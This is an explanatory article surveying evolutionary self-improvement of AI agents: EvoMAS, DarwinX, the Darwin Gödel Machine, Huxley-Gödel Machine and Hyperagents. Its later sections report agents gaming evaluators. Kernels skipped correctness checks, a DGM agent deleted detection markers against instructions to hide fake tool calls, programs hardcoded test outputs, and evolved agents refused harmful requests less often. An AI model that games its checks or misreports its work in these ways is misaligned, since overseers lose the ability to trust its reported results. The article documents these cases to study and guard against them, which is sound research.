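EvoMAS (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), developed at Amazon Web Services, searches over configurations of whole teams of agents. A configuration specifies each agent's prompt, language model and tools, and which agents pass their results to which others (the team's topology). It is a structured text file that a fixed program uses to build the team. More than 96% of the teams EvoMAS generated ran successfully. For MAS-GPT, which writes a team's program code directly, the rate was 71.5% on one benchmark and 1.2% on another.

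The pool of configurations starts with teams designed by people, such as one that takes a majority vote and one that holds a debate. EvoMAS then handles tasks one at a time:

1. A language model selects several configurations from the pool and adapts them to the task.
2. EvoMAS runs each team on the task, and another language model judges the result without seeing the correct answer.
3. EvoMAS mutates a promising configuration or crosses two, then runs and scores the child. Three rounds of this worked best.
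4. It uses the best configuration for the task and adds it to the pool. A summary of which changes helped goes into a memory for later tasks.

The score of a configuration is

R = M − βC

where M is the judge's mark out of 100, C is the number of tokens used plus 1,000 for every second taken, and β is normally one millionth. A team with a mark of 80 and a cost of 10 million scores 70, so it loses to a team with a mark of 75 and a cost of 2 million, which scores 73.

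To make a mutation, the language model reads the log of the run, identifies the main fault and changes one type of component. For example, it can rewrite every agent's prompt, but it cannot also switch the agents' models in the same step. This makes it easier to tell which type of change helped, though not which rewritten prompts did. On a set of reasoning tasks, about half of the successful mutations changed prompts, 31% changed models and 18% changed the topology. On object counting, where dividing the work helps, 42% changed the topology.

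In crossover, the child takes its whole topology from one parent and can take each agent's prompt, model and tools from either. Suppose one parent has a solver that passes its answer to a checker, and the other has three solvers that vote. The child might keep the solver and checker but use a prompt from one of the voters. That prompt's success may have depended on the other voters. A prompt that encourages bold guesses, for example, could work well when two other solvers can outvote a bad guess, but badly when there is only one solver.

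The table compares EvoMAS with the best rival in the main tests. The rivals used one language model throughout, while the full version of EvoMAS could assign different models to different agents.

| Benchmark | Best rival | EvoMAS, one model | EvoMAS, mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH (reasoning) | 48.2% | 52.8% | 58.7% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 41.8% | 44.5% | 48.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 56.4% | 60.4% | 63.8% |

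On SWE-bench Verified, EvoMAS used about 29 million tokens per task, compared with 2.3 million for a single agent. But the extra tokens do not explain the whole gain. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EvoMAS solved 42.7% of the issues, while choosing the best of ten separate attempts solved 37.8% and used 40 million tokens.

The evidence for Claude 4.5 Sonnet is less clear. The paper's main text reports 79.1% for EvoMAS and 71.4% for a single agent that kept trying until it had used the same number of tokens. An appendix reports 72.2% for EvoMAS on what appears to be the same test, which would reduce its advantage to 0.8 percentage points.

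### DarwinX and the harness of one agent

*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Salesforce, evolves the harness of a single agent, Monet, while the language model stays fixed. It is designed to address two problems. First, if a search keeps improving a single lineage, every later version builds on the first few edits, and progress can stall. Second, an edit that helps with one task can hurt another. For example, an instruction to inspect every file before starting might help with database tasks but use up the time limit on others.

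To limit such damage, DarwinX compares each child with its parent task by task. If Δ_t is the change in the share of attempts at task t that succeed, then

g = Σ Δ_t and R = Σ max(−Δ_t, 0).

The first sum, g, is the net gain, and the second, R, adds up only the losses. DarwinX promotes a child to candidate parent if g is above zero and R is at most a limit δ, though a language model also reviews the evidence. In this invented example, each harness attempts each of four tasks three times, and δ is 0.5.

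| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | g | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | | |
| Child X | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Child Y | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Children X and Y have the same net gain, but DarwinX promotes only X because Y no longer solves task 1. Y stays in the archive because its edits may be useful when combined with another variant's.

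With so few attempts, luck can decide the result. Suppose a harness solves each of ten tasks half the time and its results on all other tasks never vary. If DarwinX tested an identical copy with three attempts per task, the copy would show a net gain about 45% of the time. Its losses would average about 1.6, so a strict limit on losses would reject many good children by chance. DarwinX therefore promotes children on fairly weak evidence but tests them again, including on tasks that their lineage already solves, before they can become parents.

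DarwinX merges variants to address the dependence on early edits. Its archive keeps alternative lineages and records each variant's edits. If one variant solves tasks 1, 2 and 3 and another solves 1, 2 and 4, DarwinX can apply both sets of edits to their common ancestor. It keeps the merged harness only if that harness solves all four tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system whose agents rewrite their own code, does not merge variants.

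### Results of DarwinX

| Benchmark | Tasks used for selection | Comparison harness | DarwinX harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | the same 89 tasks | 75.5% | 83.2% |
| TerminalWorld (command-line tasks) | 94 other tasks | 61.0% | 68.3% |
| WebArena-Infinity (web applications) | 300 synthetic tasks | 43.5% | 93.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | none; harness from Terminal-Bench | 80.8% | 84.2% |

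The baseline is Monet's original harness with the same language model in the first three rows and a different harness in the last row. The average gain is about 17 points, but most of it comes from WebArena-Infinity, where the scores exclude successes that broke the rules. The other three gains are between 3 and 8 points.

On Terminal-Bench, the evolved harness did better on 36 tasks and worse on 9, so the limit on losses did not prevent all regressions. It used about four times as many tokens as before on the six tasks it newly solved, but took hardly any more steps on tasks that both harnesses solved.

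The held-out test on TerminalWorld shows how far a search can overfit. On the training tasks used for screening, the score rose from about 50% to 100%. On the 41 held-out tasks, the number solved rose only from 25 to 28, an increase that could be due to chance. A harness that had not evolved on TerminalWorld also solved 28.

The evidence for merging is weak. On TerminalWorld, the four specialised variants solved 24 to 27 of the held-out tasks, and the merged harness solved 28. On WebArena-Infinity, DarwinX rejected every merge it tried, so its largest gain came from successive edits to one main lineage. Zhang and colleagues did not test the archive, the choice of parents and merging separately.

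### Credit for parts that are copied together

Parts that a search copies together share one score, so it is hard to tell which of them produced it. When a network happens to learn well, PBT copies its settings along with its weights, even if the settings contributed nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues found that copying weights alone helped somewhat, but copying both worked best. To separate the two effects, Dalibard and Jaderberg trained a new network from scratch with the schedule that FIRE PBT had found. It scored 76.5%, slightly above the original network's 76.1%. The new network had a little more training data, but the result suggests that the schedule was responsible for the original network's performance.

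Credit also cannot always be divided between parts, because the value of one part can depend on another. Hu and colleagues tested this for the pool and the memory in EvoMAS on a smaller set of reasoning tasks.

| What EvoMAS carried over between tasks | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4% | |
| Memory only | 43.7% | 3.3 points |
| Pool only | 42.6% | 2.2 points |
| Both | 49.1% | 8.7 points |

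The separate gains add up to 5.5 points, so the other 3.2 points appear only when both parts are present. The effect of topology also depends on the rest of the system. ARG-Designer, which changes only a team's topology, scored 31.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a single agent scored 33.2%.

DarwinX added seven skills to its Terminal-Bench harness, all for checking work against the task's requirements. Because selection kept them as a set, the results do not show which ones matter. On WebArena-Infinity, it added four skills and also relaxed a rule that had confined the agent to the visible interface. Relaxing this rule could account for much of the 49.5-point gain, but nobody tested that change alone.

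A designer could remove the seven skills one at a time and rerun the benchmark, which would take 3,115 attempts with 89 tasks and five attempts at each. But if two skills do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless. Testing all 128 combinations would reveal the overlap, but would take 56,960 attempts.

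## Agents that rewrite their own code

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), introduced in May 2025, an agent produces the next variant by editing its own codebase. Unlike a Promptbreeder mutation prompt, the agent also does the scored work, which is solving programming tasks. An edit that makes it a better programmer may therefore also make it a better mutation operator.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) takes part of its name from a program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Goedel Machines* (2003). That program rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help, whereas the DGM makes the change first and then tests it.

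### How the DGM produces a new agent

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a single agent, which was deliberately simple. It consisted of a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. This agent was the first entry in the archive. The DGM then went through 80 iterations, each producing one new agent:

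1. **Choice of parent.** The DGM draws a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. **Diagnosis.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the agent's code, the log of a task it failed and the hidden tests for that task. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. **Self-edit.** The parent carries out the request on its own codebase, and the result is the child.
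4. **Staged test.** On SWE-bench Verified, the child first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140.
5. **Storage.** The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, however low its score.

Only broken agents are discarded, though these made up about half of all children. Among working agents, selection acts entirely through the choice of parents. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, its weight is

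w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. In this invented archive of three agents, the best one is not the most likely parent:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of being the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 3 | 0.125 | 28% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 61% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

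Agent B is more likely to be selected than A because A has already had three working children. C keeps a small chance, which can matter later. In the SWE-bench run, two agents in the lineage of the final best agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents, and a search that followed only improvements would have abandoned that lineage. However, each child has a single parent, so the method can't combine improvements from different lineages, while DarwinX can, and Group-Evolving Agents can through shared experience.

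Because o1 sees the hidden tests, it could pass on the answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no solutions written into the agents.

### Gains, cost and ablations

The DGM raised the share of SWE-bench tasks solved from 20% to 50%, and its score on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents could view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best one, so some of the gain came from using more computation on each task. The harnesses in the DarwinX tests scored far higher on the same benchmark, so the DGM's gain is more informative than its final score.

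Much of the SWE-bench gain carried over to other settings. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the score of the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent transferred less well. It scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20% for the starting agent, and with two other models on Polyglot it beat the starting agent by little more than one point.

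Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from the 50-task subset that the search used.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; latest working agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

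The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit impaired every later agent. Self-improvement mattered less, since the search still achieved 19 of the 30 points the full DGM gained on SWE-bench when the unimproved starting agent made every edit. The other 11 points are evidence that better agents make better edits. The share of child agents that could still edit code also supports this, at 51.3% in the full DGM and 32.5% when the starting agent made the edits.

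The compared runs differ in cost. A SWE-bench run of the full DGM takes about two weeks and costs about $22,000, while a run without self-improvement or without the archive costs about $10,000. The paper reports repeat runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so it is unknown how much the ablated versions' results would vary.

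### Selecting by lineage

The DGM assumes that an agent's score on programming tasks indicates how well it can improve itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, because a high-scoring agent may have descendants that never improve, while a mediocre one may have descendants that keep improving. Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), judges an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

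The quantity they would like to know is clade-metaproductivity (CMP), the expected score of the best agent in the clade when the search ends. Since the search is still running, HGM estimates it from the results so far:

CMP(a) ≈ S(a) / (S(a) + F(a))

S(a) is the number of tests passed by agent a and all its descendants, and F(a) is the number they failed. In an invented example, the estimate reverses the ranking of two agents:

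| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the agent itself | 30 of 50 (60%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| Passed by its three descendants | 75 of 150 (50%) | 93 of 150 (62%) |
| Passed by the whole clade | 105 of 200 (52.5%) | 115 of 200 (57.5%) |

HGM chooses the parent by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random success rate that is plausible given the clade's record, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent, so the agent with the highest estimate is not always chosen. Between these two, B would win about 84% of the time. As the budget runs down, HGM multiplies the counts, which makes the draws less random. With the counts doubled, B would win about 92% of the time.

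HGM also separates creating agents from testing them. The DGM tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks, even if its early results are poor. HGM runs one test at a time and gives more tests to agents that are doing well. It creates a new agent only when N^0.6 is at least the number of agents, where N is the number of tests so far. A budget of 800 tests therefore supports about 55 agents, with fewer than 15 tests each on average.

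HGM still copies individual agents, but it selects them by the success of their lineages. FIRE PBT similarly scored a training run by how fast a copy of it improved. A new agent has no descendants, so at first HGM can use only the agent's own results.

### How well lineages predict success

After each search, Wang and colleagues compared the figure used to choose parents with the best average score among each agent's descendants. Their weighted correlations give more influence to agents with more tests. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), an earlier system, relies on an agent's own score, as the DGM does.

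| Correlation | HGM | DGM | SICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.778 | 0.285 | 0.444 |
| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.512 | 0.406 | 0.444 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.626 | 0.383 | 0.274 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.873 | 0.357 | 0.274 |

HGM's estimate did better in every comparison, though only slightly better than SICA's on unweighted SWE-bench. It had an advantage because it uses the results of some descendants to predict the results of others. The researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant so that no result was used to predict itself.

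The reason for the weak correlations is less clear. An agent's own score may rest on as few as ten tasks, so luck can affect it heavily. Pooling test results across a whole clade reduces the effect of luck, which would improve the prediction even if the agents best at programming were always the best at improving themselves. Retesting the same agents on several hundred tasks each would separate noise from a real difference between programming and self-improvement ability.

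Starting from the same agent and using 800 tests, HGM reached 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% for the DGM and 50.0% for SICA. These scores correspond to 34, 32 and 30 tasks, so the differences could be due to chance. On Polyglot, the scores were 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%. The difference in processor time was much larger. HGM used 517 hours on SWE-bench, compared with the DGM's 1,231, and 347 hours on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. Some of that difference comes from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from the use of lineages.

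A longer run, with 8,000 tests on all of SWE-bench Verified, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Most of the gain carried over to 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite that the search had not used, where the evolved agent solved 40.1% and its ancestor 34.8%. The paper's claim of human-level design rests on a margin of one task. With GPT-5, the evolved agent solved 48.8% of the same 207 tasks, just ahead of the best human-designed agent with checked results, which used Claude 4 Sonnet. In a 2025 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues had reported 47.8% for the evolved agent, one task fewer than the human-designed agent.

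The paper also proves that a search with access to the exact CMP could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that each edit uses one unit. It gives no guarantee for HGM, which only estimates CMP. CMP depends on the best agent in a clade, but the estimate is an average, so it may miss one excellent descendant among many poor ones. HGM reduces this problem by testing strong agents more often.

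### Hyperagents

In the DGM, agents that program better may also make better edits, because editing an agent is itself programming. This does not hold in other fields. An agent that learned to write better poetry, for example, would not become better at changing its own code. The DGM's diagnosis step is also fixed, and its designers wrote it for programming tasks.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; first released in March, revised in November) makes this step editable. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work that is scored, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. The initial meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier test results and the number of iterations left, and is simply told to modify any part of the codebase. The archive works as it does in the DGM.

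The main tests used two tasks in the same run. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted or rejected a paper. In robotics reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behavior as it learns. The search used a walking task, and the held-out test was to get the robot's body as high off the ground as possible.

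Each version had five runs of 100 iterations. The table gives the median test scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robotics reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Without self-improvement (initial meta agent makes every edit) | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
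| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The full system significantly outperformed every version except the hand-customised DGM. Its lead over that version was not statistically significant on either task, and with only five runs each, the test could easily miss a real difference. Even equal performance would be useful, because nobody had to rewrite the full system's diagnosis step for the new tasks.

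The jump from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates what the system learned about reviewing. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the format the evaluator required. An agent can score far above zero by giving nearly the same answer every time, as one evolved agent did when it accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. The medians of 0.0 in the ablations therefore suggest that most of those runs never fixed the format. A better comparison is an existing human-written AI reviewer, which scored 0.630. The full system's median is higher, but its confidence interval includes 0.630.

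The robotics result has a similar weakness, since many of the starting agent's reward functions did not run. But the full system's reward functions nearly always taught the robot to jump, while those of the hand-customised DGM often left it standing. Rewarding height directly teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348.

On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%. The original DGM had improved from 14.2% to 30.7%, with the advantage of a diagnosis step designed for programming.

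### Measuring the ability to improve

A better task agent does not prove that the meta agent has improved. To measure the meta agent separately, *Hyperagents* introduces a metric called improvement@k, or imp@k. The researchers freeze a meta agent, give it a task agent A, and let it produce up to k new task agents from A and its descendants. Then

imp@k = E(A\*) − E(A)

where E is the score on test tasks and A\* is the best of the agents. They choose A\* on separate validation tasks, so that a lucky test result does not inflate the gain.

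They used this metric to test whether a meta agent that had evolved on paper review and robotics could help with a third task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. First they chose the hyperagent from each earlier run whose descendants had the highest average contribution. For an agent i, each descendant j contributes (α_j − α_i) × 0.6^d, where α is an agent's score and d is the number of generations between the two. A child that scores 0.1 more than the agent contributes 0.06, and a grandchild that scores 0.2 more contributes 0.072. Unlike HGM's estimate, this measure gives an agent no credit for its own score, only for how much its descendants improve on it.

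The researchers then transferred the task agent, the meta agent, both or neither, and allowed 50 new task agents in each case.

| Transferred | Median imp@50 | Lowest and highest of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents transferred from the hand-customised DGM had a median imp@50 of zero, so their gains on the earlier tasks had depended on the customisation. The experiment gives more direct evidence of an improved mutation operator than Promptbreeder did, because it separates the meta agent from the task agent that evolved alongside it.

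The transferred meta agents had built tools for their own work. Some tools recorded scores across generations, and others stored notes on what had gone wrong. According to one note, an attempt to make a harsh reviewer fairer had gone too far, and the reviewer was now accepting 94% of papers. Such tools are useful on any task, which may be why they transferred.

The starting graders, like the starting reviewer, scored zero because of formatting, so the imp@50 of 0.63 reflects both fixing the format and learning to grade. A further experiment avoided this problem by starting from ProofAutoGrader, a working grader written by people, and the gain was much smaller. After 200 iterations with a transferred meta agent, accuracy rose from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test tasks and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark, which includes tasks that the search had used.

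### What the agents may edit

| Part | DGM | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and workflow for solving tasks | editable | editable |
| Procedure that decides what to change | fixed: o1 with a hand-written prompt | editable |
| Choice of parents | fixed | fixed in the main runs |
| Evaluator and tasks | fixed | fixed |
| Language model | fixed | fixed |
| Number of iterations | fixed | fixed |

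A hyperagent can also edit its memory, its error handling, and how many times it calls the language model. It can therefore use more compute in each iteration, up to a time limit, but it cannot add iterations. The researchers kept the remaining parts fixed to improve safety, prevent agents from tampering with the evaluation, and make runs comparable.

Agents can cheat even when the evaluator is fixed. They never see the held-out test tasks, but they can still learn to exploit the training score. In a separate DGM experiment, one agent removed the markers that the evaluator used for checking.

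In a preliminary test, *Hyperagents* also made the method for choosing parents editable. The runs began with random choice, and the most recently added agent selected the parents in each iteration. The scores below are averages over paper review and robotics, again as medians of five runs.

| Choice of parents | Test score |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
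| Hand-written rule | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

The hand-written rule is the DGM's, except that the midpoint of 0.5 in the formula becomes the average of the three best scores so far. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the advantage of a carefully designed rule over random choice remains unproven here, as it did in the code searches. Within a few iterations, every editable run had replaced random choice with a version of a standard method called the upper confidence bound. It adds to each agent's score a bonus proportional to

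√(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

where N is the total number of children so far and n is the agent's own number. The bonus is largest for agents with few children, so the method resembles the DGM's rule.

Some of the evolved rules also gave a bonus to recent agents. The agent applying the rule is always the most recent one, so it was favouring itself. The paper does not suggest that the bonus spread for this reason, and favouring recent agents can make sense when a search is making progress. But an agent that controls the choice of parents could favour its own lineage regardless of its score. Under a fixed rule, an agent can gain more descendants only through its score and its record of working children.

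### Is the improvement accelerating?

*Hyperagents* presents self-accelerating improvement as a long-term goal and states that its results do not establish it. The experiments used fixed tasks, fixed evaluators and frozen language models, and improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations. The paper suggests that the fixed tasks may have caused this plateau and proposes evolving new tasks alongside the agents.

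In the closest test of compounding, transferred hyperagents continued evolving on olympiad grading for 200 iterations, with the meta agent again free to change. They reached a median of 0.640, not significantly different from the 0.610 reached by runs from the original starting agent. The earlier evolution therefore seems to have given them a better starting point more than it raised the score they could reach. For improvement to accelerate, each generation of meta agents would have to improve on the previous one by a larger margin than before. One could test this by measuring imp@50 for meta agents from successive stages of a run, with the same starting task agent and computing budget each time. The published experiment compares only two stages, before and after evolution.

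The computing budget matters because the paper counts iterations, and evolved agents may use more computation in each one. A run of 100 iterations on paper review and robotics uses about 84 million tokens, including 33 million for editing. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) concludes that when agents design other agents by repeated sampling and testing, the gains rarely justify the extra cost. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) avoids the cost of testing with a system called ELITE, which builds each new agent by reasoning about the code. ELITE does not use candidates' task results to guide this process, so it does not select agents by score.

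Other tests also give reason to expect only modest gains. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), coding agents had to build agents for tasks such as competition mathematics and programming. Only 5 of 39 configurations beat the average of the human-built baseline, and none fully surpassed it on SWE-bench. *Beneath the Surface* compared 16 winners of evolutionary searches with their starting harnesses, running each harness eight times on the same tasks to measure how consistently it solved them and how many different ones it could solve. Eight winners did better than their starting harnesses on both measures, and three did worse on both.

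## Variants that win by exploiting the test

Evaluator exploitation means raising a score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. It can begin by accident. If one candidate in a thousand triggers a flaw in the scoring program, and the flaw is worth more points than real improvement, selection will copy that candidate. This happened in two Sakana AI systems in 2025. Outsiders found the problem in the first, and the developers found it in the second.

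### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that evolves kernels for Nvidia's graphics processors, rewarding speed (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer*). The evaluator compared each kernel's output with that of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and timed the kernels whose output matched. Across 250 operations, 186 kernels ran at least as fast as PyTorch. Their median speedup was 1.52 times, but a few appeared to run more than 50 times as fast.

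A Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check (Import AI, 2025). One user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with very different results. Sakana confirmed the flaw and found further exploits in the benchmark's tasks. In a statement copied in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company apologised and said it had made the evaluation and timing code more robust.

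A bogus kernel with an enormous speedup could spread because the search used earlier kernels as examples for new ones. Each prompt contained up to five earlier kernels that had passed the check, ordered from slowest to fastest, and an archive supplied successful kernels as examples for other operations.

In Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a later version of the system on 200 of the operations. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49, a better indication of the real gain, when they excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some kernels had shown fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, and a few such values can dominate an average. For example, if nine kernels run 1.5 times as fast as before and one more appears to run 100 times as fast, the mean speedup is 11.35 while the median is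 still 1.5.

The rebuilt evaluator tests each kernel with several starting states and input settings, and times it in more than one way. The benchmark's developers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab also revised their tasks and tests. Their *KernelBench v0.1* describes programs that contained a new kernel but never ran it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

Language models sometimes write that they have used a tool when they have not. In the DGM, a model produced a fake record of running and passing a set of software tests, and later steps relied on that record. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an attempt to remove this fault through evolution in a separate run.

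The agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. The evaluator searched the model's own text for these markers, because a marker there meant the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could earn up to one point for avoiding such imitations and a second for using tools in every call, with scores averaged over three tasks.

One agent scored 1.67 with real changes, including code that looked for fake tool calls and removed them. Another reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. It had removed the markers the evaluator used to detect these calls, despite an explicit instruction to leave the markers alone. The agent continued to make fake tool calls, but the evaluator could no longer detect them.

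The developers caught this because the archive records every change in a lineage. They had already hidden the checking functions from the agents, because agents cheated more often when they could see these functions, but the agents could still edit the code that produced the evaluator's evidence. A search that returned its top scorer would have chosen the cheating agent over the one that had partly solved the problem.

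### Flaws, overfitting and luck

A variant's score can be misleading because the evaluator is flawed, because the variant overfits (it suits the test tasks better than the tasks people care about), or because it was lucky. New tests help to tell these causes apart.

| Cause of the high score | Do offspring inherit it? | Score if the same tasks run again | Score on new tasks with the same scoring code |
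|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed evaluator | yes | still high | usually still high |
| Overfitting | yes | still high | falls |
| Luck during the run | no | usually falls | usually falls |

Over a long search, exploiting flaws in the test and overfitting to it are more dangerous than luck, because later variants can inherit and build on them. Overfitting and luck are not sharply distinct, since a variant may happen to suit the 16 questions in a small test. Testing it on new questions will expose this, but rerunning the same ones will not.

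A language model used as an evaluator can be flawed, just as scoring code can. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a system in commercial use whose prompts were scored by a model acting as judge. One mutation adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations that the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Testing on new cases with the same judge would probably have shown the same false improvement.

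*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example of overfitting. The study gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of single features, and held back tests that combined those features. One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. The search kept a candidate that just stored the expected outputs of the visible tests, so it passed 97% of them and none of the held-out tests. The search chose it over an earlier candidate, a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

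Such deliberate shortcuts were rare in SpecBench. More often, an agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports that 73.8% of kernel optimisations and 46.8% of algorithm optimisations raised the visible score without improving results on held-out tasks. Longer searches can make the problem worse. The share of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures count lucky and overfitted programs together with those that exploit a flaw.

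### How large a lucky lead can be

Suppose 100 variants all have a true score of 50, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the best variant will appear to score about 57.5. With ten variants, the highest error is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, and the best variant will appear to score about 54.6. In both cases the search appears to have found an improvement, although all the variants are equally good.

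An error of this size is not unusual. If a variant gets half of all possible questions right, the standard deviation of its score is 12.5 points on a 16-question test and 3 points on a test of about 280 questions.

Real variants also differ in ability. If true scores vary with standard deviation s and errors with standard deviation e, and both follow a bell curve, the best variant's expected true lead over the average is

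true lead = apparent lead × s² / (s² + e²).

If s and e are both 3, the best of 100 variants will appear to score about 60.6 but have a true score of about 55.3. The selected variant is better, but half of its apparent lead is luck. Animal breeders use the same relation to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage will appear in its offspring.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of questions. Another 600 questions stayed out of the search. After 11 to 20 rounds, the score on the small set had become inflated by an average of 13.6 points when the set had 16 questions, 7.2 when it had 64 and 1.7 when it had 256.

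Most rewrites after the first round did harm, which increases the bias. Suppose a rewrite truly lowers the score by 3 points and the error again has a standard deviation of 3. It will still appear better about 16% of the time, and the loop will then record an average gain of 1.6 points.

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not help over whole runs. One such rule chose the best rewrite on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Stricter rules may not have helped because an instruction with a lucky score is already hard to replace, so the simple rule becomes stricter as the run continues. Larger question sets gave more reliable scores, but they improved the final instructions only for question classification, not for school mathematics.

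GEPA's validation scores had the same bias, overstating its gain by as much as 26 points when it used 16 validation tasks. GEPA can use up to 300 tasks, which should make the bias much smaller.

### Harm that the score leaves out

An accurate score can still omit something that matters. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents that improve at ordinary tasks become less safe. They examined changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order of its steps).

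To test changes to memory, the researchers had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software tasks and store strategies from them. To test changes to workflow, they had a system called AFlow search for 20 rounds for the sequence of model calls that solved the most programming problems. They asked both agents to write harmful code before and after these changes. They also tried adding a short instruction for the changed memory agent to treat its memories only as references, and one for the changed workflow agent to consider safety when combining answers.

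| | Before | After | After, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

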